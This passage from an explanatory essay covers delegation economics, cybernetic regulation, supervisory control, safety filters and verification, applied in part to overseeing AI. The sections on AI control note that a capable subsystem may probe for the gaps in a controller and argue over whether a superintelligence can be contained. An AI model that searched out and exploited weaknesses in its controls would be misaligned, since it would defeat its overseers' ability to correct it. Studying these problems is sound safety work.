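The cap is less useful when the information gap is larger. If needs run from 0 to R, the best cap is R − b, and the expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³/R with that cap and R²/12 with a fixed budget. With b = 0.1, doubling the range from 1 to 2 quadruples the loss under a fixed budget, to 0.333, but halves the amount by which the cap reduces the loss under full discretion, to 0.0007. As the manager knows less, the surgeon's judgement becomes more valuable and the result depends more on the aims they share.

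### One budget for many decisions

A manager can do much better by limiting many decisions together. Suppose the surgeon buys ten kinds of equipment, each with its own independent need between 0 and 1 million dollars, and wants b too much of each. Instead of ten caps, the manager sets one budget of $5 million, which is ten times the average need. The surgeon would like to overspend everywhere but can't, and because losses are squared, it is best to spread the shortfall evenly. Each item then gets its own need plus or minus the same small amount. (The calculation lets spending on an item fall slightly below zero, as the standard model does.)

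With n items, the manager's expected loss per item is at most 1/(12n), whatever the bias. This bound is 0.0083 for ten items, compared with a loss of 0.0417 under separate caps when b = 0.25, and 0.0008 for a hundred items. High and low needs tend to balance, so the manager can predict the total without knowing any more about each need.

Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, summarises more general versions of this result. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking independent decisions brings the principal's payoff close to the best possible as the number of decisions grows. Alexander Frankel showed in 2016 that a limit on a weighted total is optimal if losses are squared, the bias is constant, and the states are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Kleiner himself gives conditions under which a convex permitted set is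 optimal when decisions have several dimensions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its options, as a budget does. His results can also show how best to link just a few decisions.

A budget corrects the surgeon's wish to spend more on everything, but not favouritism towards particular items. Suppose the surgeon wants $300,000 too much for each of five items, such as surgical robots, and the right amount for each of the other five. Under a fixed total, the robots each get $150,000 too much and the other items each get $150,000 too little, on average. This adds 0.0225 to the loss per item, and changing the total cannot remove it. The manager could set separate budgets for robots and for everything else, but would first have to know that the surgeon favours robots.

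The manager also has to estimate the average need correctly. If the estimate is off by $100,000, every item is off by that amount, which does as much harm as an uncorrected bias of the same size.

### Buying from suppliers who know their own costs

A hospital buying surgical equipment faces two information gaps, because the surgical department knows what the equipment is worth and the supplier knows what it costs to make. In *Delegated Contracting* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Thereze and Vaidya study an organisation that buys through a division. The organisation cannot talk to the supplier, but it can restrict the menus of prices and quantities that the division offers. Only the division knows the benefit of each unit, and it is willing to pay more per unit than the organisation is.

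The best restriction is again a cap, under a standard condition on how likely different benefits are. The division may offer the supplier whatever menu it prefers, up to a maximum, and a division that wants to go further must use the largest permitted menu. The organisation can get the same result by limiting expected spending. It does not need to design the menus, which can be complicated, because it and the division disagree only about how much to buy, and both want to buy any given quantity as cheaply as possible.

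A limit on expected spending still requires the organisation to know what a menu is likely to cost. Thereze and Vaidya show that the organisation can sometimes instead set a maximum price for each quantity, which a clerk could check against an invoice. In the version of the model for which they prove this, the organisation loses nothing by using the simpler rule if high-cost suppliers are more common than low-cost ones. Otherwise, a division eager to buy more might drop some intermediate quantities from its menu to push suppliers into larger orders.

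This result depends largely on the shared interest in low prices. Thereze and Vaidya mention kickbacks as one reason a division might want to buy too much, but the division in their model still dislikes spending. If officials received a share of the price, they would no longer look for the cheapest way to buy a given quantity, and the organisation could not safely leave the menus to them.

Another of their examples shows what a principal can lose by working only through restrictions. Two partners own a business, and the principal wants it to go to whichever partner values it more, without putting in any money of its own. The principal can always arrange this by communicating with both partners, provided neither owns more than three quarters and their values come from the same distribution. If it can only restrict the offers that one partner makes to the other, it cannot guarantee this outcome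 under any division of ownership.

### Whether the closest ally is the best choice

In the standard case, the manager should prefer the surgeon with the smaller bias, because the loss, b² − (4/3)b³, rises with b up to ½. The manager should also give that surgeon more freedom, because the cap, 1 − b, is higher. Researchers have called both recommendations the *ally principle*, but one can hold without the other.

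*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) replaces the continuous range of needs with a few equally likely, equally spaced levels. Suppose the department needs nothing, $500,000 or $1 million. If the manager permits only those three amounts, a surgeon who needs $500,000 but wants $700,000 will choose $500,000, because it is closer than $1 million. The manager gets exactly the right spending from any surgeon with a bias below $250,000.

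With larger biases, the manager has to move the permitted amounts. According to Anesi and Seidmann's formula, the best amounts are about $33,000, $567,000 and $1,033,000 for a bias of $300,000, and $100,000, $700,000 and $1.1 million for a bias of $400,000. The more biased surgeon gets the same number of options, but higher ones, so closer allies no longer get more freedom. The manager still does better with the less biased surgeon, losing about 0.002 on average instead of 0.02, and Anesi and Seidmann prove that this holds throughout their model.

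The gaps between the permitted amounts help here by stopping the surgeon from choosing a slightly inflated figure. Anesi and Seidmann compare them with a judge's instructions to a jury, which forbid jurors to compromise on a manslaughter conviction when they think the defendant may have committed murder but definitely did not commit manslaughter. In an earlier version, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) also give an example where the states are not equally likely and greater uncertainty makes delegation less valuable, unlike in the standard case.

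Ball and Gao's model contains an exception to the advice to choose the closest ally. Their agent starts ignorant and decides how much effort to put into learning the state. If the bias is small, the best permitted set has a cap and also excludes the decision the agent would make in ignorance, along with those near it.

For example, a surgeon biased toward spending $100,000 more than is needed, who knows only that the average need is $500,000, would spend $600,000. If the manager forbids everything between $500,000 and slightly more than $700,000, the surgeon can no longer choose that figure and has more reason to find out the actual need. A surgeon who still doesn't find out will spend $500,000, which the manager would also choose without knowing the need. An unbiased surgeon would already choose $500,000 without knowing the need, so the manager could give that surgeon more reason to find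 out only by forbidding the amount that is best for the hospital when the need is unknown. Ball and Gao show that the manager can therefore be better off with a slightly biased surgeon than with an unbiased one, depending on how much effort it takes to find out the need.

In this model, limits partly replace rewards, because the manager uses the surgeon's own preferences to encourage effort. To do this, the manager must know what the surgeon would do without knowing the need, and how hard the need is to find out. If finding out takes a lot of effort, the best set of permitted amounts may even include one that both consider too high at every level of need, because the chance to use it when need is greatest makes learning more attractive.

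### When more expertise makes things worse

In the standard case with b = 0.1, a less informed surgeon can be better for the manager than a fully informed one with the same bias. Suppose one surgeon can tell only which quarter of the range contains the need, and the manager permits four amounts, $125,000, $375,000, $625,000 and $875,000, which are the midpoints of the quarters. This surgeon wants to spend $100,000 more than the midpoint of that quarter, but the nearest permitted amount is the midpoint. The expected loss is 1/192, or about 0.0052, compared with 0.0087 for a fully informed surgeon under the best cap.

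The same four amounts would not work as well with the fully informed surgeon. When the need is $240,000, that surgeon wants $340,000 and will choose $375,000 rather than $125,000. A surgeon who knows the need precisely can find the cases in which a small bias is enough to justify the next higher amount.

Anesi and Seidmann prove that, with at least four levels of need, for every intermediate bias some less informed agent is better for the principal than the expert. The principal loses nothing by choosing the expert when the bias is small enough, and gains nothing from delegating when it is large enough. The agent may also prefer to know less. In one of their examples, a defence lawyer who would have to report a client's planned perjury avoids asking overly detailed questions. A manager who controls which reports the surgeon sees could likewise gain by withholding some detail, limiting the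 surgeon's information rather than spending.

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) finds a similar effect when both parties first see a shared signal, such as an algorithm's prediction. A better-informed agent can leave the principal worse off when the shared signal favours the action that the agent likes less. Suppose the signal puts the chance that a patient needs an operation at 25 per cent. The manager would want to operate only above 50 per cent, but the surgeon would operate above 30. With no further information, the surgeon does not operate and is wrong in 25 per cent of cases. Now suppose the surgeon also has a weak test that moves the chance to 35 or 15 per cent, equally often. The surgeon operates at 35 per cent and is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and does not operate at 15 per cent and is wrong 15 per cent of the time. The overall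 error rate rises to 40 per cent.

A perfect test would remove these errors, so the harm comes from information that is just good enough for the surgeon to act on the bias. The same paper finds that closer alignment never makes the principal worse off, so in its setting an agent's better aims are safer for the principal to rely on than its better information.

### Options that the expert does not mention

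So far the manager has been able to name every amount the surgeon could spend, but the surgeon may know of machines that the manager has never heard of. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal in this position. When the principal knows every option, a list of permitted options and a list of forbidden ones are equivalent. Otherwise, a list of forbidden options leaves the agent free to take harmful ones that nobody thought to forbid, so Auster and Pavoni mostly study lists of permitted options. But the principal can permit only the options they can name, and the agent can influence the list by deciding which options to mention.

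In the standard case with b = 0.25, a manager who knew every machine would set the cap at $750,000. Suppose instead that the manager knows only the machines that cost up to $650,000, and the surgeon mentions one for $840,000 but nothing in between. If the manager permits the $840,000 machine, the surgeon will buy it whenever the need exceeds $495,000. The average need in those cases is about $748,000, which is closer to $840,000 than to $650,000, so the manager should agree. Compared with the $750,000 cap, the surgeon's expected loss falls from 0.0417 to 0.0235, and the manager's rises from 0.0417 to 0.0440.

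The manager reasoned correctly and wrote the best permitted set they could from the options they knew. The surgeon broke no rule and told no lie. Auster and Pavoni identify conditions under which the agent gains by hiding moderate options in this way, and find that the scope for it grows with the gap in awareness. They suggest that a biased purchasing manager would propose products with relatively extreme features and leave out the moderate ones.

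A related 2022 paper provides some evidence of this outside the model. Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors and found that less knowledgeable investors reported receiving menus with fewer products and perceived those menus as more extreme. The theory predicts this pattern if financial advisers hide moderate products. But the investors described their own menus, and those who know little about finance may forget products or see ordinary ones as extreme, so the survey does not show that advisers hid anything.

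The manager can partly make up for a short list by letting the surgeon propose new options once the need is known. For a given initial list, Auster and Pavoni find conditions under which this always helps the manager. However, a surgeon who expects to be able to propose options later has less reason to mention them at the start. The manager also cannot compare a later proposal with those the surgeon would have made had the need been different, and so learns less about the need from it than someone who knew all the machines would. The manager therefore accepts many proposals, which benefits both sides in the equilibrium that Auster and Pavoni study.

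## What a simple controller must know and be able to do

Delegation theory assumes that limits will be enforced, while cybernetics and control engineering study what a device needs to keep something else within limits. Many of these devices are very simple. A thermostat is little more than a thermometer and a switch. Whether such a device can enforce a limit depends on how many kinds of disturbance it meets, and on what it can measure and do before harm occurs.

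### Counting disturbances and responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the smallest variation in outcomes that a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses. For example, an unheated room might be anywhere from 1 to 8 degrees too cold, in whole degrees, depending on the morning. The heater can be off or add 4 degrees. Someone who knows how cold the room would be turns the heater on only when the shortfall would exceed 4 degrees. The room then ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too cold, so the two settings reduce eight disturbances to four outcomes.

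A heater with two settings cannot reduce eight kinds of morning to fewer than four room temperatures. At any one setting, each kind of morning produces a different temperature, so each setting can bring at most one kind to a given temperature. Two settings can bring at most two kinds to the same temperature, so eight kinds need at least 8/2 = 4 temperatures. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of log₂ 8 = 3 and the responses a variety of log₂ 2 = 1, which leaves at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. A heater with eight suitable settings could hold the room at a single temperature.

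Meeting the bound is necessary but not sufficient. If the second setting added only 1 degree, the best use of it would still produce four outcomes, but the room would be 1, 3, 5 or 7 degrees too cold. The law concerns only the number of outcomes, not how good they are. It also assumes that the person at the heater knows which morning it is. If the occupants don't mind a room that is 4 degrees too cold, two settings are enough. The number of responses a controller needs therefore depends on how narrow its target is, and prevention usually has a wider target than steering.

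The count also assumes that every disturbance gets through to the room. Insulation might make each pair of neighbouring mornings feel the same indoors, leaving four disturbances instead of eight. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, includes a term K for such buffering:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses in bits. With K = 1, the two-setting heater can bring the room down to 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit, or two temperatures. With K = 3 the room needs no heater settings at all to stay at one temperature.

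Ashby gave the example of a tortoise's shell in a 1956 passage reproduced in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 9* (2019). The shell reduces many kinds of blow and bite to almost nothing without responding differently to any of them. He put the fencer at the other extreme, wearing no armour and having to meet each thrust with a suitable parry. Limits can work like the shell. If a pharmacy doesn't stock a drug, every plan that depends on finding it there is blocked, and the manager doesn't need to foresee any of those plans.

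People often quote the law in a stronger form that leaves out buffering. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, states as a theorem that complete control of an environment requires a regulator with at least as much variety as the environment. Heylighen and Joslyn argue that this form does not hold in general. Their example is a bacterium with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, that still copes with an environment full of different foods and poisons.

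But the bacterium can act repeatedly. Ten successive choices between two actions can produce 1,024 (2¹⁰) different sequences, so a count of two understates its variety. The example does show that a controller with few responses can do well if it has time to repeat them and survives in the meantime.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects to calling the principle a law. He describes it as "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways of controlling a system. He is right that the result follows from counting, but a tautology can still rule out a design, such as one meant to hold the uninsulated room at one temperature with two settings. Counting cannot establish how many disturbances matter in a real case, and people usually disagree about that number.

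### What the good regulator theorem proves

A second result from cybernetics seems to require that a controlling layer understand what it controls. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system that takes various states with certain probabilities and a regulator that responds to each state with an action. State and action together determine the outcome. They call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how widely they scatter, is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this, one without needless randomness, always responds to the same state with the same action.

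To prove this, suppose the regulator sometimes responds to the same state with different actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one would reduce the scatter, so this regulator is not the best possible. The best regulator must therefore bring each state to a single outcome. If several actions lead to that outcome, it can always use the same one.

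The rule for the heater meets this description. It is a function from eight kinds of morning to two settings, and it "models" the weather only in that you can tell from the setting whether the shortfall would have exceeded 4 degrees. The explainer *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that the function can even be constant. A level crossing with its barriers locked shut keeps cars off the line whatever traffic arrives, so the entropy of the outcome is zero even though the crossing models nothing. The same explainer repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit. This would kill the occupants, but the entropy of the outcome is also zero.

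John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* argues that the best regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state of the system and then chose its action, but the good regulator theorem does not imply that anything inside the regulator does so. Wentworth offers a modified theorem with conditions under which an optimal regulator must build an internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model in them. Their own version of the theorem depends on how an outside observer can interpret a successful regulator.

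The theorem requires a manager's responses to depend on the right distinctions, and somebody has to know which those are, but the manager does not have to understand surgery. Conant and Ashby's point about timing matters more for enforcement. A regulator that reacts only to errors has to let some error occur first, so it can never remove all variation. A cow avoids this by sensing cold air at its skin and producing more heat before its blood cools. Where the first error is fatal, as with a train approaching a broken bridge, a controlling layer has to act on the cause before the error occurs.

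### From variety to human control of AI

The two results suggest a quick argument that people cannot control an AI system more capable than they are: a controller needs as much variety as the thing it controls, and the more capable system has more variety than people do. A milder version concerns methods of oversight. *The CASE Framework* (2026), on AI agents in companies, cites recent work arguing that an audit at a single point in time cannot match the variety of a fleet of agents that choose their own paths.

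The quick argument mistakenly equates capability with variety. A chess program that can beat any human player still chooses among only about 35 legal moves in a typical position, or a little over 5 bits of variety. Its capability lies in choosing good moves. An arbiter who plays badly can still reject every illegal move, because the rules are the same however good the player is. Weather has enormous variety but no capability. The argument also assumes that the controller needs a separate response to each disturbance, but an animal's shell or a locked door works without responding to disturbances.

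Capability matters because a capable subsystem may look for the state that the regulator handles worst, whereas Conant and Ashby assume that the system's states occur with fixed or slowly changing frequencies, as weather does. A fence with one broken panel in a thousand stops 999 out of 1,000 sheep that push at it in random places, but it doesn't stop a sheep that walks along it until it finds the gap. A limit's record of blocking accidents is therefore weak evidence that it will hold against a subsystem that is better than the controller at finding gaps.

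*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses requisite variety more cautiously. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and lists four requirements: setting and changing goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough variety, and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with those above them. People can lose control if any of the four fails. On this account, AI far short of superintelligence could cause such a loss, and so could things unrelated to AI.

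Chin and colleagues count having too little power, reacting too slowly and not reaching far enough as forms of insufficient variety. A guard who checks an entrance once every three minutes leaves an intruder about two and a half minutes to get in. A company that can handle one request for information may fail when a thousand arrive at once. Chin and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in practice. A heater whose owner has capped its output to save fuel may fail in a blizzard that it could have handled at full power. Similarly, officials with the legal power to shut down an AI service have little effective variety if the hospitals that rely on it could not cope without it.

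These examples illustrate the framework rather than test it. A weak heater, a short fire hose and a slow guard have little in common beyond not being good enough, and if any such failure counts as insufficient variety, the category is so broad that Dewhurst's complaint about tautology applies again. The idea is more useful when someone can quantify it. If AI agents make 3,000 payments an hour and a reviewer can check 30, the reviewer sees 1 per cent of them, however clever the reviewer is, while software that enforces a spending limit can check them all.

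Chin and colleagues, like Bennett, note that tighter rules usually leave a subsystem less able to adapt. For example, a delivery company that fixes every driver's route has to reroute drivers itself whenever a road closes.

*The CASE Framework* reports that an increasingly common answer to the problem of speed is to let machines absorb the variety while people set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that the added monitoring tools may become black boxes themselves, making it even harder for people to judge whether they are in control. This danger is smaller if the machine that enforces the boundary is simple enough for people to verify.

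### Supervisors that only disable events

Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, survey the mathematical theory they founded for controlling systems that change through abrupt events, such as computer operating systems. A *supervisor* watches the events of the system under control, which is called the *plant*. In its original form, the theory models control by constraint alone. Reniers and Cai (2024) explain in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* that the supervisor may only enable or disable events, while the plant decides which of the enabled events takes place.

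A canal lock's two gates must never be open together. The commands to open the gates are *controllable* events, which the supervisor can disable. A boat's arrival is *uncontrollable*, because the supervisor can't prevent it. The supervisor enforces the rule by disabling the command to open either gate until the other has closed. It needs no information about boats, cargo or navigation.

Some rules are impossible for any supervisor to enforce. Let K be the set of permitted sequences of events. K is controllable if, whenever a permitted sequence has occurred and an uncontrollable event can come next, the longer sequence is also in K. Otherwise, the plant can leave K through an event that the supervisor cannot disable. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) gives the example of a machine that may break. The rule "the machine never breaks" is not controllable, because breaking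 is an uncontrollable event.

If the machine can break only while it is running, a supervisor can enforce the rule by never letting it start. To rule this out, engineers also require the supervisor to be *nonblocking*, meaning that the plant can always still complete its task. For this machine, no supervisor can both enforce the rule and be nonblocking. Even a nonblocking supervisor guarantees only that completion remains possible, so the plant may still sit idle, like the courier in the depot. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) adds the aim that the supervisor restrict no more behaviour than these requirements make necessary. Among the supervisors that enforce a rule, this one leaves the subsystem the most room to use its own abilities.

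The supervisor must also observe enough of the system. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the classic result that a suitable supervisor exists if and only if K is controllable and *observable*. Observability roughly means that the supervisor never has to treat two histories differently when they look the same to it. If the canal lock has no sensor on the lower gate, the supervisor cannot tell when it is safe to open the upper gate, so it must either always forbid opening it or risk a flood. The theory also assumes that the supervisor reacts fast enough, as *Communicating Processes with Data for Supervisory Coordination* (2012) makes explicit.

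Reniers and Cai extend the theory to supervisors that can force certain events to happen before an uncontrollable one does. Such a supervisor can let the machine run if it can force the machine to cool down before it breaks. Forcing events goes beyond closing off options, but it can enforce rules that disabling events alone cannot. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* applies this to supervisors that see only some of the events.

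An algorithm can construct a supervisor from a model of the plant and a list of requirements. *Development of a 3D Digital Twin of the Swalmen Tunnel* (2021) reports that researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology have applied this method to Dutch tunnels, bridges and locks. This is good evidence that the mathematics can handle real infrastructure, but it doesn't show how the supervisors perform over years of service. Building the model is the hard part. Thirty components with two states each have 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and if the model omits an event that matters, the proof does not cover the real tunnel. As with Manheim and Homewood's fuel injector, the controller can be simple in operation only if its designers understand a great deal.

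### A simple controller in reserve

An aircraft without commands eventually crashes, so disabling commands does not protect it. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which provides a fallback. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system, while a simpler, thoroughly verified controller stands by. Engineers work out in advance the set of states from which the simple controller can still recover, and a switch hands control to it before the system leaves that set.

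Nobody has to verify the complex controller or understand how it works. If it is usually right, the system gets most of the benefit of its greater capability. If it is usually wrong, the simple controller runs the system most of the time, and the system performs about as well as it would have without the complex one. Sha points to the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

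When the simple controller takes over, it flies the aircraft rather than just restricting what another controller may do. This still counts as enforcement because the simple controller only keeps the aircraft within the limits, while something else chooses the destination.

The US Air Force has used a related system on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot rolled it upright and pulled up, and compares it with a stored terrain map. It takes over when further delay would make the recovery too late. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn. The system has no information about the mission and could not fly one. But pilots can override it, so its success shows that a simple device can protect skilled people from their own lapses. It does not show that one could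 restrain a pilot who wants to fly low.

### A speed limiter worked through

Suppose a neural network drives a car, nobody understands how it makes its decisions, and a separate limiter can apply the brakes. The road ahead is clear for 40 m, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s². A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2 × 5) to stop. Stopping within 40 m requires v² to be at most 400, so the limiter allows at most 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. If the limiter works, the car will not hit an obstacle at the end of those 40 m, whatever the driving software commands. As the clear distance shrinks to 10 m, the permitted speed falls to 10 m/s.

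Railways use the same principle. The European Train Control System calculates a braking curve from the distance a train may still travel and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast. Neither device needs to predict what the driver or the software will do next, because the calculation covers everything they could do.

The guarantee depends on the limiter's assumptions being true. The table gives the result of braking from 20 m/s when one assumption at a time is false.

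| Condition | How it fails | Result | Speed that would have been safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the hazard | The road is wet and braking is only 2.5 m/s² | The car hits the obstacle at 14.1 m/s | 14.1 m/s |
| Trustworthy sensor | The sensor reports 40 m when only 30 m is clear | The car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s | 17.3 m/s |
| Time to act | The brakes take one second to respond | The car hits the obstacle at 14.1 m/s | 15.6 m/s |
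| Safe fallback | The car stops on a level crossing | The car is in the path of a train | None |

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how badly a simple controller can fail when its sensor is unreliable. Software meant to keep the nose from rising too far relied on one sensor, which gave false readings on both flights. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots, who were far more capable, tried to pull it up. Giving a simple layer the power to overrule a capable subsystem removes some dangers but adds the risk that the layer itself is wrong.

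A safe fallback is often the hardest of the four to find. A car can usually stop safely, but a surgeon halfway through an operation or the operator of a power grid can't. Switching a system off is less likely to be safe the more a society depends on it.

### Limits that look ahead

The limiter in the example acts only at the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. *Control barrier functions* let engineers design a smoother one. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) give an overview of the method in *Control Barrier Functions: Theory and Applications*. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car with clear distance d,

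h = d − v²/10.

The controller then requires that h never fall faster than some multiple γ of its present value, so the closer the car gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. If the car accelerates at a, then h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/5), and the requirement becomes

a ≤ 5(γh/v − 1).

If γ is 1 per second, a car travelling at 15 m/s with 40 m clear has an h of 17.5 and may accelerate by at most 0.83 m/s². The filter changes the driving software's command only as much as this limit requires, so a command of 0.5 passes unchanged and a command of 3 is reduced to 0.83. At 18 m/s with the same 40 m clear, h is 7.6 and the car has to brake by at least 2.9 m/s². When h reaches zero, it has to brake at the full 5 m/s².

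The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lets people anywhere run their own programs on its small mobile robots. Barrier functions adjust the programs' commands just enough to prevent collisions. The laboratory can do this without understanding the programs, but it must know where every robot is and how the robots move.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a similar device is called a *shield*. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one automatically from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace any unsafe action the learner chooses. If the model is accurate, the rule holds even early in training, when the learner is still trying things at random.

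A shield often has to forbid an action before anything goes wrong. For example, a water tank must always hold between 10 and 100 litres, and its valve has to stay in position for three seconds after each change. The tank gains up to 2 litres a second with the valve open and loses up to 1 with it closed. The shield must therefore forbid opening the valve above 94 litres and closing it below 13. A tank with 96 litres is still within its limits, but opening the valve could make an overflow unavoidable, so a monitor that checked only the present level would intervene too late.

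All these devices depend on a hazard that somebody can define and measure. Some actions of AI agents, such as making payments, pose hazards of this kind. For a payment limit, the hazard is a total above a fixed sum, the sensor is the account's ledger, and the fallback is to refuse the payment. There is time to refuse it because software can hold the payment until the check is complete. The hazards in a piece of advice or a long program are harder to detect, and no instrument measures, for example, whether legal advice will ruin the client. A simple controller can limit how much advice an AI system gives and to whom, but that does little to protect against wrong advice.

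### Whether a superintelligence can be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes a more general argument, based on the theory of computation, that no controller, simple or complex, could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. It considers a checker that always correctly decides whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, one can write a second program that harmlessly simulates T on I and then does something harmful. This second program causes harm if and only if T finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so the checker cannot exist. Since a superintelligence could in principle run any program, no checker could correctly judge everything it might do.

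The proof of Turing's theorem is sound, but it applies only to a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. A controlling layer can instead accept only programs written in a form it can check and reject all others, including many harmless ones. Linux does this with small programs that users want to run inside the operating system's core. A verifier admits a program only if it can establish that the program finishes and stays within the memory it is allowed to use. Even a fairly simple checker must itself be checked for errors, however, and engineers have had to fix some in the Linux verifier.

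A controlling layer also does not need to predict what its subsystem will do. A monitor that halts a program before a forbidden step, as in Schneider's theorem, has to recognise the step when it comes, but does not have to predict whether the program would ever take it. The car's limiter likewise works without predicting where the software will take the car.

These replies show that undecidability does not rule out containment, but not that people could contain a useful superintelligence. Restricting the system to checkable programs may exclude most of what makes it valuable. Checking also needs an exact definition of harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument. Today's language models illustrate how little the halting problem may matter in practice. The calculation that produces each word always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so a checker could immediately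 confirm that it halts. The checker still could not determine whether the finished text will hurt somebody.

The field of *AI control* studies safeguards meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm even if the systems try to subvert those safeguards. In related work, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that weaker overseers can keep a stronger agent's average rate of bad outcomes close to a target the overseers choose. The proof assumes that a safe baseline action is always available and that the overseers learn after each action how much harm it did.

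Both assumptions resemble conditions for the speed limiter: a safe fallback and a trustworthy sensor. The guarantee concerns a long-run average, so it suits small, frequent, repairable harms much better than a single irreversible disaster. It also requires that somebody can recognise harm after it happens. Recognising a bad payment may take a day, but a subtle flaw in a bridge design could go unnoticed until an engineer as good as the designer finds it or the bridge collapses.

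## Checking work that the overseer could not have done

Someone less skilled than the designer can sometimes find a flaw. A child who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but would take much longer to find the two factors given only 8,051. Where such a check exists, a controlling layer can use it as a constraint by letting through only the outputs that pass, so nobody has to list the permitted outputs in advance.

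Acceptability now depends on the test, which must pass only tolerable outputs. Enforcement requires that nobody can use an output that failed or tamper with the test. The subsystem still has to provide direction.

### Checking a matrix product

Computers multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices, when they run neural networks, among other tasks. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. Suppose a supplier with better methods delivers a matrix C and claims that C = AB. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the claim without recomputing AB.

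The checker picks a list r of n random zeros and ones, and computes A(Br) and Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, and the check does this three times, for a total of 3n², or 3 million. The two results always match if C = AB, and differ at least half the time if C is wrong.

To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Row i of Dr is a sum that includes this entry when the j-th digit of r is 1 and omits it when that digit is 0. Whatever the other digits are, these two sums differ, so at most one of them can be zero. The checker therefore has at least an even chance of picking a digit that exposes the error.

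For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the supplier delivers a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the checker misses the error. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C.

After 20 trials with fresh random lists, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, just below one in a million. For n = 1,000, those trials take 60 million multiplications, or 6 per cent of the work of computing the product.

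The bound also covers errors that a supplier has chosen carefully, provided the supplier delivers C before learning r. A supplier who knew that r would be (1, 0) could hide an error in the second column. But the checker chooses r with new coin tosses in each trial, so the errors it would miss can change from trial to trial, and even a highly skilled supplier cannot predict the tosses.

### Holding a stronger prover to the truth

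In an *interactive proof*, a checker (the *verifier*) also questions the party making the claim (the *prover*). Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who sees two colours can always answer correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ, even though the verifier cannot see the difference.

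*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) states the two properties that such a proof needs. It is *complete* if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a correct answer, and *sound* if no cheating prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a wrong one.

The same idea works for very long calculations. Take the formula g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 3y, and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 11 when x and y can each be 0 or 1. With two variables, the verifier could simply add the four values, but with 30 variables there would be more than a billion. The verifier and prover can instead proceed as follows:

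1. The verifier asks for the sum over y only, as a formula in x. An honest prover sends 5x + 3.
2. The verifier checks that the values of this formula at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11. The verifier then picks a random number, say x = 7, for which the formula gives 38.
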